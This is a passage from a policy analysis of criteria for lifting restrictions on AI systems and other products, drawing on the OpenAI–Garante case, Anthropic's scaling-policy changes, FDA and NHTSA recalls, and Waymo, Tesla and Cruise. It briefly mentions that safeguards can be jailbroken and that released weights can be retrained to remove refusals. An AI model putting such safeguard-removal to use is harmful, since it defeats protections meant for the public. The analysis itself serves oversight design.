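The speed was impressive. The restricted company could carry out every measure itself, the dates were clear, and most of the results were visible on a public website. It is more doubtful that the listed measures corresponded to the harm.

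| Concern | Measure on the list | What an inspector could confirm | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| People did not know how OpenAI used their data | Publish a notice for users and non-users | The notice is online | Few people read it |
| No legal basis for training | Stop relying on a contract with users, and cite consent or legitimate interest instead | OpenAI cites a permitted basis | The new basis is not valid either |
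| False statements about real people | Let people request correction, or deletion if correction is technically impossible | The request form works | The model keeps inventing facts about others |
| Children using the service | Ask users' ages at once, and introduce real age checks by September 30 | The question appears | A child lies |

The list addressed the first concern quite well. Data protection law gives people a right to information, so publishing it removes much of the harm whether or not they read it. OpenAI said it could not yet correct errors in the model and offered deletion instead, which the list allowed, so ChatGPT could go on generating false claims about anyone who hadn't complained. The age question was the weakest proxy, since the children the Garante wanted to protect could click the same button as adults.

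The Garante lifted the restriction without finding that OpenAI had complied with the law. It kept investigating, and in December 2024 it fined the company €15 million for violations that included training on personal data without an adequate legal basis. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed. Separating the decision to lift an order from the ruling on compliance is worth copying, because a regulator will hesitate to lift an order if it fears losing its whole case by doing so.

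The list suited harms that a company can reduce with notices and forms. A similar list for a model that could help make a biological weapon (publish a safety policy, add a reporting form, ask users to confirm that they mean no harm) would be just as easy to check, but the model could be as dangerous as before. The drafter should ask whether a developer could complete each item without reducing the danger.

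### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to pausing if its safeguards did not keep up with a model's abilities. The company removed that commitment in February 2026. By then, it had not refused a pause that the old policy required, and it said it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels.

The main argument for the change was that the danger to society comes from all developers together, so if a careful company paused alone, careless ones would determine how fast AI advances. The careful company would also lose its chance to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

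Let *r* be the risk that a pause removes by keeping Anthropic's next model from being built or released, and *d* the risk it adds by letting less careful rivals get ahead. Pausing alone makes the world safer only if

*r* > *d*.

Anthropic fears that *d* is large, but it could be negative. Williams and Freund of GovAI argue that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have spurred others to act. If it had persuaded a government to regulate, rivals would have become less dangerous too. Nobody can measure *d* before trying a pause, so the collective-action argument is plausible but not decisive.

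Anthropic gave other reasons. Its thresholds had turned out to be more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that the risk was high either. The political climate had turned against regulation. Some of the safeguards it had imagined for later levels were also more than any single company could achieve, and the research organization RAND had described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have defined the future safeguards to be easy to satisfy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

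Anthropic's old promise to pause was never quite as firm as it sounded. According to GovAI, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version had a much broader exception, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the thresholds without equivalent protections. Many readers still thought the promise was binding, and critics complained that Anthropic had let them think so.

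Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to view it more favorably. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its own models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could openly drop the promise and publish more about its risks, which they think was the best option. They also worry that companies that copied Anthropic's first policy will now drop their own promises without publishing more about their risks.

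The charge that Anthropic broke a promise seems fair as a criticism of how it presented the policy, but weaker as a claim that it breached a commitment. A policy that its author can amend states present intentions, and Anthropic should have told readers so more plainly. Dropping the old policy also had a real downside, because Anthropic used to have to explain why it was not pausing, and now outsiders have to explain why it should. Anthropic later chose to delay a training run, so a company may slow down without a promise, but it can then also decide for itself when to resume.

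### Clauses that depend on competitors

Anthropic replaced the general promise with narrower ones in an appendix to the policy. The two that can require a delay apply only once Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold.

If there is "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is instead strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Whatever its own models can do, Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to catch up if a competitor has a markedly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar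 cost. This promise does not necessarily include a delay.

These promises leave a large gap. If a single rival is two months behind and has poor safeguards, Anthropic does not have a clear lead and its competitors are not all safe, so neither promise to delay applies. The gap is deliberate, because Anthropic expects a pause to backfire in that situation, but that situation may also be the most likely one. Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover.

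The conditions are also hard to check. Whether a rival will "soon" have a dangerous model depends on information the rival keeps secret, and Anthropic acknowledges in the appendix that it will often lack the information to know which scenario it is in. When the evidence is unclear, Anthropic doesn't have to delay. The first promise also ends if a competitor catches up, even though the model is as dangerous as before.

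The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI lower its own required safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

| | Anthropic's appendix | OpenAI's clause |
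|---|---|---|
| What sets it off | A clear lead, or good safeguards at every relevant rival | A rival's release without comparable safeguards |
| Effect | Anthropic must delay | OpenAI may loosen |
| If the evidence is unclear | No duty to delay | The existing safeguards stay |

OpenAI's default is safer, and a rival's public release is easier to verify than its future plans. But the minimum is still low. If OpenAI normally required its filters to withstand 2,000 hours of expert attack (an invented figure) and a rival's filters failed after 50, OpenAI could lower its requirement to 51 hours and still have stronger filters than the rival. Only OpenAI's own judgment about overall risk would prevent this. If several companies adopted the clause, the least careful developer would set the minimum for all of them.

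A drafter who accepts the collective-action argument can tie the commitment to events that outsiders can check. For example, a pledge to halt at a stated threshold could take effect once four of five named companies had signed it, so that a company that signed early would not risk pausing alone. Amodei warns that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and will need government support, so the companies would have to ask competition authorities first.

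### Rules for changing the criteria

Even a well-chosen judge can't protect a criterion that the restricted company may rewrite. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between February 24 and July 8, 2026. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust, which can object but has no veto. Anthropic must publish the new version, with a record of the differences, no later than the day it takes effect, so outsiders might not learn of a change until that day.

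On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed its level 3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, meaning employees capable of stealing a model. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4 and put that standard into force for the first time. Anthropic explained that the main biological threat came from large numbers of people using a jailbroken model, not from theft, and that few employees could steal one. That may well be right, but when a company weakens a standard about a week before applying it, outsiders can't tell whether it was correcting a mistake or making the standard easier to meet.

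Four rules would remove most of the suspicion:

- The proposer publishes any change at least 30 days before it takes effect.
- The proposer gives reasons, and states how the most recent model would have fared under both the old wording and the new.
- Any loosening needs the consent of a body that the proposer can't appoint or dismiss.
- Nobody changes a criterion between the registration of a test and the ruling on it.

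The third rule needs a definition of "loosening", because companies tend to describe their amendments as clarifications. A change is a loosening if any result that would have failed before would now pass. By that standard, Anthropic's July change to the automated-research threshold was a loosening, because some steady growth that could have crossed the old threshold can't cross the new one. Consent to the change might have been easy to get, since the old wording arguably missed its target.

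When a regulator imposes the restriction, an official who fears blame may be tempted to raise the pass mark just as a developer is about to reach it. The freeze on changing the criteria during a pending test therefore has to prevent tightening as well as loosening.

One objection to making criteria hard to change is that bad ones need to be fixed quickly. Anthropic has found several mistakes in its own policy, and keeping them would have made nobody safer. The leaked federal bill would make criteria too hard to change. According to Hashim, it would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could fix a criterion that had stopped working.

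A month's notice usually does little harm. Anthropic, for example, thinks a model could cross the automated-research threshold as soon as early 2027, so it had time to announce its April and July 2026 changes 30 days ahead. Waiting is more dangerous when a criterion proves too lenient partway through a test. A narrow exception like the one in the FDA's trial agreements would let the decider suspend the test at once for up to 60 days, or longer if the outside body agrees.

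The outside body could also be too cautious and refuse a sensible loosening of the criteria. To limit that risk, the drafter can let the proposer run the old and new criteria side by side on the next model, with the old ones still binding. The body will find it harder to keep refusing if the new test catches every fault that the old one caught, at half the cost. If the new test misses a fault, the company will learn this before relying on it.

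## Confirming that a fault has been corrected, as recall law requires

Many restrictions begin with a particular fault, such as a car that drives into roadworks or a filter that attackers can get past. The exit criterion then has to establish that the fault has been corrected. Product recalls raise the same problem, because a company removes or corrects a product it has already sold and somebody has to decide when the work is complete.

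A recall remedy has to work, and it has to reach the products people are using. Checks under recall law are usually better at confirming the second. An inspector can count returned boxes or updated cars, but finding out whether a repair prevents accidents takes tests or time.

Reach and quality count equally. Let *c* be the share of products that the remedy has reached, and *e* the share of the hazard that it removes from each of them. If the hazard is spread evenly across the products, the share of it that remains is

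1 − *c* × *e*.

A perfect repair that reaches 75% of products leaves 25% of the hazard, while a half-effective repair leaves about 50% even if it reaches 99% of products.

### How the FDA ends a recall

The FDA oversees recalls of food, drugs, medical devices and other products. Companies start most of these recalls themselves. Each recall has a strategy. According to FDA's *Investigations Operations Manual* (2022), the strategy covers how far down the distribution chain the recall goes, whether the public needs a warning, and how extensively the company must check the results.

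Those checks come in five levels, which FindLaw's *Recall strategy* reproduces from the federal regulations.

| Level | Share of recipients the company contacts |
|---|---|
| A | 100% |
| B | More than 10% but less than 100% |
| C | 10% |
| D | 2% |
| E | None |

According to FDA's *Regulatory Procedures Manual*, the "effectiveness checks" in recall regulations verify that recipients got the recall notice and acted on it. They don't test whether the fault was corrected, so a shop that returned every faulty pump passes the check even if the replacement pumps have the same fault.

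The percentages are also a poor way to set a sample size. Suppose 10% of shops never got the notice. If the product went to 1,000 shops, a level C check contacts 100 of them and will almost certainly find some that did not get it. If the product went to 50 shops, the check contacts only five, and there is a 58% chance that all five got the notice. A drafter should set a minimum number of checks as well as a percentage.

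The FDA audits the company's work too, at least for the more serious recalls. The office in charge normally assigns these audits within 10 working days of the recall notice and asks for results within another 10. For corrections that take longer, such as new software, it considers splitting the audits, so that some confirm that recipients know about the correction and later ones confirm that they have completed it. An AI regulator could split its audits the same way, because a customer who acknowledges a security notice may not have installed the patch.

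The legal standard for ending a recall is much vaguer than these procedures. Under the regulation, the FDA ends a recall once it determines that the company has made "all reasonable efforts" to remove or correct the product. It must also be "reasonable to assume" that the product has been removed or corrected, to a degree that fits the hazard. FDA staff apply this standard by reviewing audit results, the company's status reports, records of what happened to the product, and any reports that it is still on sale. Two officials with the same file would probably reach the same decision in most cases, even though the regulation sets no specific threshold.

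The regulation does not make the end of a recall depend on fixing the cause of the fault. Before ending a recall in the most serious class, staff do fill in a form with fields for the root cause and the company's preventive action, and a second FDA office must agree. But a bakery could account for every contaminated loaf while its mixing machine was still dirty. The FDA has other powers over the bakery, but under the manual, staff should not wait for enforcement action before ending a recall. That is sensible if everyone understands that the end of a recall covers only the loaves already sold. A drafter who borrows the procedure for AI needs a separate condition for letting the developer resume.

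The rules for infant formula are stricter. *Termination of an infant formula recall*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a company that wants to end its recall to submit information showing that its recall strategy has been effective. The FDA responds within 15 days, and the company must continue the recall until it receives final written notice of termination. For most other products, the FDA aims to terminate the recall within three months of the company completing it.

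AFDO's *Recall Modernization* (2022), a paper from an association of food and drug officials, found that recalls typically come too late in an outbreak to prevent further illness. It also reported that people continue to fall ill from products they eat after the recall announcement. Checks on recipients start after the notice goes out, so they can't detect that an otherwise well-run recall came too late.

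### Import alerts and clean shipments

The FDA uses a different test at the border. An import alert lets it detain a foreign company's shipments without examining each one. To regain normal entry, the company typically has to show that it has fixed the cause of the violation and then bring in several shipments in a row without a problem. Many alerts require at least five.

Five clean shipments are weak evidence that a fault has been corrected. A supplier with contamination in one shipment out of five would have a 33% chance of passing all five tests, since 0.8<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.33. By the formula in the section on testing, five clean shipments rule out only a contamination rate above 45%. The supplier also knows which shipments count and can take special care with them. The decision therefore has to rest mainly on the evidence about the cause, and testing the shipments mainly helps to catch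 companies whose paperwork was wrong.

Asking for both would still improve most AI restrictions. Waymo, for example, could be required to explain why its cars entered closed lanes, and then complete the 600 staged encounters in the earlier table. If Waymo explained that the software misread a certain arrangement of cones, the tester could include many closures with that arrangement. Without an explanation, the tester would have to guess which closures to include.

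### Vehicle recalls end one car at a time

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees vehicle recalls in the United States. A manufacturer that decides its vehicles have a safety defect must report it to NHTSA, normally within five working days, and must notify owners and provide a free remedy. The manufacturer designs the remedy, and NHTSA doesn't approve it in advance.

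Dealers may not hand over a new car under recall until it has received the remedy. This works as an exit criterion for each car. Anyone can look up a car's identification number to see whether a recall is outstanding, and a repaired car can go on sale while an unrepaired one of the same model has to wait. Federal law does not place the same ban on used-car dealers, which leaves a large gap.

Manufacturers also report how many cars they have dealt with. Across the industry, the share usually ends up around two-thirds to three-quarters, because many owners ignore the recall letter or have sold the car. Software has changed this. Of four Tesla recalls, two needed only an over-the-air update. One was for Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and the other was for cars that might not detect an unlatched hood (NHTSA, *Recall Quarterly Report 24V554*, 2026). Owners had to visit a workshop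 for the other two, which involved air bags (NHTSA, *Recall Quarterly Report 24V967*, 2026) and loose exterior trim (NHTSA, *Recall Quarterly Report 25V170*, 2026). The last two columns of the table apply the formula above.

| Recall | Months since first owner notices | Cars remedied | Hazard left if the remedy works fully | Hazard left if it is half effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot controls (software) | 23 | 98.8% | 1% | 51% |
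| Unlatched hood (software) | 21 | 99.3% | 1% | 50% |
| Air bag that may tear (workshop) | 16 | 75% | 25% | 63% |
| Trim that can detach (workshop) | 6 | 46% | 54% | 77% |

If the Autopilot update were only half effective, the Autopilot recall would have removed about the same share of its hazard as the trim recall had after six months, assuming the trim repair worked perfectly. The Autopilot recall would look more than twice as successful if judged only by completion figures.

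### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Tesla's Autopilot steers and keeps its distance from other traffic, but the driver must keep paying attention. In an investigation that began in 2021, NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. On December 12, 2023, Tesla filed a recall of 2,031,220 cars because the system's controls might not do enough to prevent misuse. The remedy was a software update. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 90% of the cars had been dealt with by the end of March 2024, and all but 23,728 by the end of 2025.

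NHTSA closed its original investigation on April 25, 2024 (NHTSA, *Additional Information Regarding EA22002*, 2024), and opened a recall query the same day, an inquiry into whether a remedy is adequate. The opening document, NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), lists 20 crashes and cites concerns from early tests of updated cars. Tesla had told the agency that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse it, so a car could count as remedied while that part was switched off.

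The 20 crashes are weak evidence that the update failed. More than two million cars had the system, and without knowing how far people drove with it before and after the update, nobody can say whether crashes became rarer. One of NHTSA's tests is more informative. The agency covered the driver-facing camera and could not find a difference in when the warnings began between cars with and without the update, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). Tesla could fairly answer that few drivers cover the camera and that the update might help more when the camera is working.

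NHTSA does not appear to have published a closing report on this inquiry, more than two and a half years after opening it. The agency finished two other recall queries sooner, taking less than six months for the one in NHTSA's *Recall 19V-293 Post Remedy Failures* (2025) and about 26 months for the one in its *Loss of Power Brake/Steering Assist Post Recall 22V089 Inspection* (2026). Tesla has continued to report an excellent completion rate for a remedy that NHTSA has questioned.

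If the two sides had agreed on a test in December 2023, it could have settled much of this before the update went out. The test might have used 200 staged lapses of attention, half with the camera covered and all on default settings, and required a warning within five seconds in at least 190 of them (these numbers are invented). The two sides could still have argued about whether five seconds was short enough, but the results would have shown whether the update passed.

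Tesla is well placed to design the remedy because its engineers know the software and can change it quickly. But frequent warnings annoy customers, which gives the company a reason to choose a mild remedy. NHTSA also noted that Tesla had released other updates that appeared related to the same concerns without including them in the recall, and said it would look into why. A drafter can let the developer design the remedy and have someone else test whether it works.

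### Waymo's recalls

Waymo owns and operates its robotaxis, so it doesn't have to persuade anyone to bring in a car for a recall. Getting remedies to the cars is hardly a problem, and almost all that remains is to confirm that the remedies work.

| Recall | Cars | Fault | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Passing stopped school buses | NHTSA opened a recall query in November 2026 |
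| June 2026 | Nearly 4,000 | Driving past ramp closures into construction sites | Cars entered a freeway closure in November 2026 |
| November 2026 (two recalls) | 4,488 | Entering closed freeway lanes; not staying stopped for police hand signals | One of the two had no fix on November 30 |

Waymo's school bus recall covered 3,067 cars (Wilson, 2026, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*). Waymo told NHTSA that it had finished updating them on November 17, 2025, 23 days before it filed the recall, so the completion rate was already 100% at filing. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query because "a majority" of the incidents it had identified had happened after the update, according to the agency's filing, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

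That finding shows that the update did not eliminate the problem, but it may still have helped. Suppose NHTSA had counted 12 incidents in the two months before the update and 20 in the ten months after it (again, invented numbers). Most incidents would have come after the update, yet the monthly rate would have fallen from six to two. NHTSA treats the real total as confidential, so outsiders can't do this calculation.

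Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Citations are a doubtful measure of illegal passes, because somebody has to record the violation and write the ticket. The Austin school district documented 19 violations, but NHTSA's summary lists only eight citations from the district. Schools also close for much of the summer, so the cars would have met few school buses in some of the months since March. A better measure would be the number of illegal passes per 1,000 encounters with a stopped school bus, taken from the cars' own recordings and checked by someone outside the company.

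Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, reported that Waymo's June recall came after several cars drove past ramp closures. Waymo announced two more recalls on November 20, and one was again about entering closed roadway, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The June remedy may have failed, or it may have fixed ramp closures as intended while the software mishandled closed lanes for a different reason. Waymo could therefore call the November fault a new defect, even though the danger to a construction worker would be the same. To prevent a dispute over whether the original fault was corrected, an exit criterion should name the hazard ("entering any part of a road that is closed to traffic") instead of the technical fault.

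Waymo still had no fix for one of the November recalls as of November 30, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Manufacturers should announce recalls early, and the reporting duty would be much weaker if they could wait until they had a remedy. But early announcement leaves a period in which the fault is known but can't yet be repaired. California's freeway order covers part of the danger in that period, but it doesn't cover traffic officers on ordinary streets. A drafter should therefore require an interim limit that matches the fault and lasts until the remedy has passed its test.

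### How long to watch after a repair

When nobody can stage the hazard realistically, the decider has to wait and see whether incidents stop. The rule of three from the section on testing gives a rough length for the wait. Let *m* be the number of incidents that the old fault would have caused during the period of observation. If there have been none, the new rate is, with 95% confidence, below

3/*m*

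of the old rate. To show that a repair has at least halved the danger, the decider needs to watch until the old fault would have caused six incidents. To show a reduction of 90%, the decider has to wait for the equivalent of 30.

Suppose Waymo's cars used to pass a stopped school bus illegally once in every 500 encounters. After the update, 3,000 encounters without a violation would show that the rate had fallen by at least half, and 15,000 would show that it had fallen by at least 90%. The criterion should count encounters rather than months, because a fleet that doubles in size will meet buses twice as often. It should also require more encounters if the old rate was estimated from only a few incidents, since that rate is then uncertain too.

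This method suits frequent, minor faults. If a model had given real help with a biological weapon, nobody would wait for the equivalent of 30 incidents, so the developer would have to rely on testing and on an explanation of the cause.

### Closing a case without finding that the remedy works

Regulators have limited staff and often close a case because other dangers are more pressing. In January 2025, NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Actually Smart Summon, which moves an empty car through a parking lot. The agency counted 159 incidents, including 97 crashes, and no injuries. Tesla released six software updates during the investigation, and NHTSA closed it in April 2026 without a recall.

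Electrek's *NHTSA closes Tesla Smart Summon probe after 159 incidents* reported that the agency considered the updates adequate. But in the closing document it quotes, NHTSA gave the rarity and mildness of the incidents as its reasons, and added that closing the case was not a finding that no safety defect existed. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the agency also closed a 2022 inquiry into 695,000 Teslas over unexpected braking, citing low demonstrated hazard.

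Both decisions may be sensible uses of a small staff, but they become misleading when a company or a politician later cites the closed case as proof that the problem is solved. An FDA recall can also end without clear evidence that it worked. If the company has gone out of business and there is too little information to judge, field staff have to ask headquarters how to terminate the recall.

An exit criterion for AI can require the closing notice to state its grounds. The decider would choose between "the remedy passed its test", "the harm is too small to pursue" and "there is not enough evidence to tell". The restriction would end automatically only if the remedy passed. Lifting it because the harm was small would require a separate, signed decision. If there was not enough evidence, the default rule would apply, and nobody could later describe the lack of evidence as a pass.

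### When every copy can be updated at once

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for every user in an afternoon, so a completion rate is of very little use, as with Waymo. The rate can also miss places where the fault may remain. Business customers may have set their software to use an older version, a cloud company may host a separate copy, and an internal setting may switch the new filter off. The developer should have to list every place where the model runs, as a food company lists the shops it supplied. A tester can then check all of them, the equivalent of level A, because a computer can query a thousand services as easily as ten.

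Companies that can update cars quickly are also tempted to skip the recall. In 2021, after Tesla changed Autopilot through an over-the-air update, NHTSA asked whether the company would file a recall or explain why not. In its letter, quoted by Teslarati, the agency pointed out that manufacturers must start a recall when they determine that their vehicles contain a safety defect. Even if every car already has the fix, skipping the recall means that the public gets no description of the defect and no completion reports, and NHTSA has no recall to reopen. An AI rule could similarly require a developer to publicly disclose any repair to a safeguard within, say, five working days, with the dangerous details removed.

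Updating every user at once makes it harder to measure whether the repair worked, because no unrepaired copies remain in use for comparison. For a minor fault, the developer could update a random half of its users first and compare the two halves for two weeks. For a serious fault, this would leave the other half exposed to a known danger. A better option, which car manufacturers lack, is to keep the old version in a closed test environment and give both versions the same 10,000 requests, including the ones that exposed the fault. If the old version fails 200 times and the new one twice, most of the improvement is probably real.

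The fault can also come back if a developer returns to an earlier version because the new one is slow, or retrains the model and undoes the repair. Any version deployed later should therefore have to pass the same test.

### When nobody can call the copies back

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer recall them. Nobody has a complete list of the people who hold copies. The FDA has a similar difficulty with products that shops sold for cash, but those products eventually get eaten, wear out or expire. Weights don't expire, and recovering 99 of 100 copies achieves little if the owner of the last one can duplicate it in minutes.

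The developer can still publish a corrected version, and websites that host models can remove the old one. How much this helps depends on the hazard. Suppose 10,000 people have downloaded a model that sometimes gives dangerous medical advice by mistake, and 9,900 of them install the correction. Most of the danger has gone, because the users wanted good advice. If the fault is instead that the model will help design a weapon, the 100 people who keep the old version will include anyone who wanted that help. The formula at the start of this section assumes that the hazard is spread evenly, so it would show a 99% reduction even though the danger had barely fallen.

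A correction may later be undone. People who have the weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, so a fix that relies on the model refusing requests protects only against users who leave that fix in place.

The developer therefore has to meet the exit criterion for a restriction on publishing weights in full before release. Provisional approval, which the FDA uses for some drugs, would not work here because the regulator could not withdraw the weights after release. When estimating the harm of lifting the restriction too early (*L*), the decider should not lower the estimate to account for later repairs against misuse.

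If a dangerous model has already been released, the remaining remedies are outside the model. Software companies can fix the flaws it finds, and firms that make DNA to order can screen for the sequences it might suggest. An exit criterion for emergency measures after such a release would have to measure those defenses. For example, it might require that firms handling 95% of orders for synthetic DNA catch at least 99 of 100 disguised test orders. The 95% figure would still be a completion rate, and a determined buyer would look for a firm that handles some of the other 5% of orders.

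## Lifting a restriction in stages and reimposing it

When a restriction is lifted all at once, the decision has to rest entirely on evidence collected while it was in force. If that evidence is thin, decision-makers must either risk lifting the restriction too early or keep restricting a system that may be safe. A staged exit loosens the restriction in steps, each with its own pass mark. Each step allows more use, which produces evidence for the next.

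### What a small first step is worth

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the danger remains, and that lifting the restriction too early would be 50 times as harmful as keeping it needlessly (*L* = 50, *K* = 1). The expected harm is 0.1 × 50 = 5 from lifting it now and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 from keeping it. Someone with only those two options would therefore keep the restriction, despite a 90% chance that the danger has gone.

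Suppose the decider can open the system to 2% of its users first. If harm grows in proportion to use, this trial has an expected loss of 0.1 × 50 × 0.02 = 0.1. If the trial has a 95% chance of exposing a danger when there is one, a clean result lowers the probability of danger from 10% to about 0.6%. That is below the break-even point of 2%, so the decider can lift the restriction. The trial will sometimes miss the danger, which adds 0.1 × 0.05 × 50 = 0.25 to the expected loss. The total for staging is therefore about 0.35, plus any loss from the delay, compared with 0.9 for keeping the restriction.

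The saving disappears if the trial is unlikely to reveal the danger, or if the decider can't close the system again afterward.

### Rules for a staged exit

Each stage needs a minimum number of encounters with the hazard, just as a repair does. The table gives a hypothetical schedule for returning a robotaxi fleet to freeways after its cars have driven into closed lanes.

| Stage | Use allowed | Required before the next stage | What sends the fleet back |
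|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 cars with a specialist at the wheel | 600 closures without an entry | An entry restarts the count |
| 2 | 50 cars with nobody at the wheel | 3,000 closures without an entry | Two entries within 3,000 closures: back to stage 1 |
| 3 | 500 driverless cars | None | Two entries within 1,000 closures: back to stage 2 |

A fleet that enters one in every 200 closed lanes it meets has a 5% chance of passing stage 1. If it then went straight to 500 cars, which might meet 500 closures a day, it would enter a closed lane two or three times a day. In stage 2 it meets only 50 closures a day, and its second entry, which comes after about eight days on average, sends it back.

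The threshold for lifting a restriction should be stricter than the threshold for imposing it. If both use the same threshold, a borderline system will keep crossing it by chance, and the restriction will be repeatedly lifted and reimposed. The next table compares two rules for a fleet that meets 1,000 closures a month, with specialists driving whenever the restriction is in force.

| | One mark | Two marks |
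|---|---|---|
| Restriction lifts after | 1 clean month | 3 clean months in a row |
| Restriction returns after a month with | 1 entry or more | 2 entries or more |
| Fleet that enters 1 closure in 1,000: average time from one lifting to the next | 4 months | 34 months |
| Fleet that enters 1 closure in 20,000: average wait for lifting | 1 month | 3 months |
| The same safer fleet: average time before the restriction returns | 20 months | 69 years |

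The second rule is safer as well as steadier. Under this rule, the borderline fleet drives without specialists about 11% of the time, compared with 37% under the single mark. However, the safer fleet has to wait two months longer.

Waiting for a second error before reimposing a restriction makes sense when the error usually hurts nobody. If someone dies, or a model gives real help with a weapon, the restriction should return the first time it happens. The drafter should list such events by name and state how far back the system should go after each one, since a return to the previous stage is often enough.

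Somebody also has to be able to act before the decider has finished investigating. A fleet that meets 500 closures a day and enters one in 200 of them would enter about 15 more during a six-day delay. Whoever sees the danger first should be able to order a brief stop, which the decider should then have to confirm or let expire.

### California's permit stages

California lets driverless cars onto its roads in stages. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarizes the rules the state adopted in April. A company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it may apply to operate commercially. Ordinary cars must complete 50,000 miles in each testing phase, and heavy trucks 500,000.

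The rules set a minimum test mileage but no maximum number of failures. The minimum is also small. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, a fleet would need to drive 78 times as far, or 3.9 million miles, without an injury to show that it does no worse than human drivers. The test miles can show that a car copes with ordinary traffic, but not that it injures fewer people than human drivers do.

The rest of the decision depends on judgment. The 2018 rules required manufacturers to certify that they were satisfied their own vehicles were safe (CalChamber Alert, *State OKs Driverless Testing, Public Use Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2018). Manufacturers must still do this, but they now also submit a safety case covering at least 14 areas, which the DMV evaluates. The DMV then has to be satisfied that the cars pose no "unreasonable risk". The rules do not define that phrase, as Covington's *California's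 New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) points out.

California DMV's *Order to Adopt* handles expansion after the first permit better. A company needs fresh approval to add a new type of road, enter a new area or raise its top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. For ordinary cars, each of these applications requires another 25,000 test miles and an updated safety case.

The rules also allow faster restrictions for more urgent risks. Emergency officials can declare an area off limits, and the company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes. The DMV can restrict a permit immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard", but for less urgent risks it must give 30 days' written notice. The DMV can limit the fleet's size, roads, hours or weather, or require a person in the car, so it can restrict a fleet without stopping it entirely.

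### Cruise's suspension in 2023

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, lost its permits after one regulator had loosened restrictions on it and another had tightened them. In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission, which separately regulates robotaxi services, allowed paid rides in San Francisco at all hours with no limit on fleet size. The city had asked the commission to expand service incrementally and set safety requirements first, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney applauds DMV decision and reiterates call on CPUC* (2023). The same month, after a Cruise car struck a fire truck, the DMV halved the company's permitted fleet of 300 driverless cars (NACS's *Cruise Self-Driving Cars Suspended in San Francisco* (2023)).

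On October 2, a vehicle hit a pedestrian, who fell into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard, ran over the pedestrian and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath, moving about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video that Cruise showed officials the next day ended at the first stop, and the company did not mention that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the second movement from another agency, received the full video on October 13, and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24.

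The California DMV's order suspending Cruise would last until the company demonstrated "appropriate action to correct the deficiencies that caused the suspension". *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) added that the suspension had no set length, that Cruise could still test with a safety driver, and that the department had given the company the steps for reinstatement. The statement doesn't list those steps, and the DMV would approve reinstatement only when Cruise had completed them to the department's "satisfaction". The form for requesting reinstatement had fields for a name, a signature and a date.

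An outsider could therefore check whether the DMV had reinstated Cruise, but not whether reinstatement was justified. The order named two deficiencies, and each needs its own test. To test the car's behavior, the DMV could have required it to stay still after every one of 200 staged collisions with a dummy (the number is invented). To address the missing footage, it could have required Cruise to hand over complete recordings within 24 hours of any injury. The 2026 rules only partly address the footage problem, because they require companies to store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the movement Cruise left out happened after it.

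Cruise never regained its driverless permits, and the public never learned what would have satisfied the DMV. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

### Waymo's return to freeways

Waymo opened its freeway service to the public in November 2025, paused it in May 2026, resumed it in July and stopped it again in November. During the May pause, a spokesperson told FOX Business (*Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*) that the company was integrating "recent technical learnings" and expected to resume soon. The statement included no test that outsiders could use to check whether the service was ready to resume.

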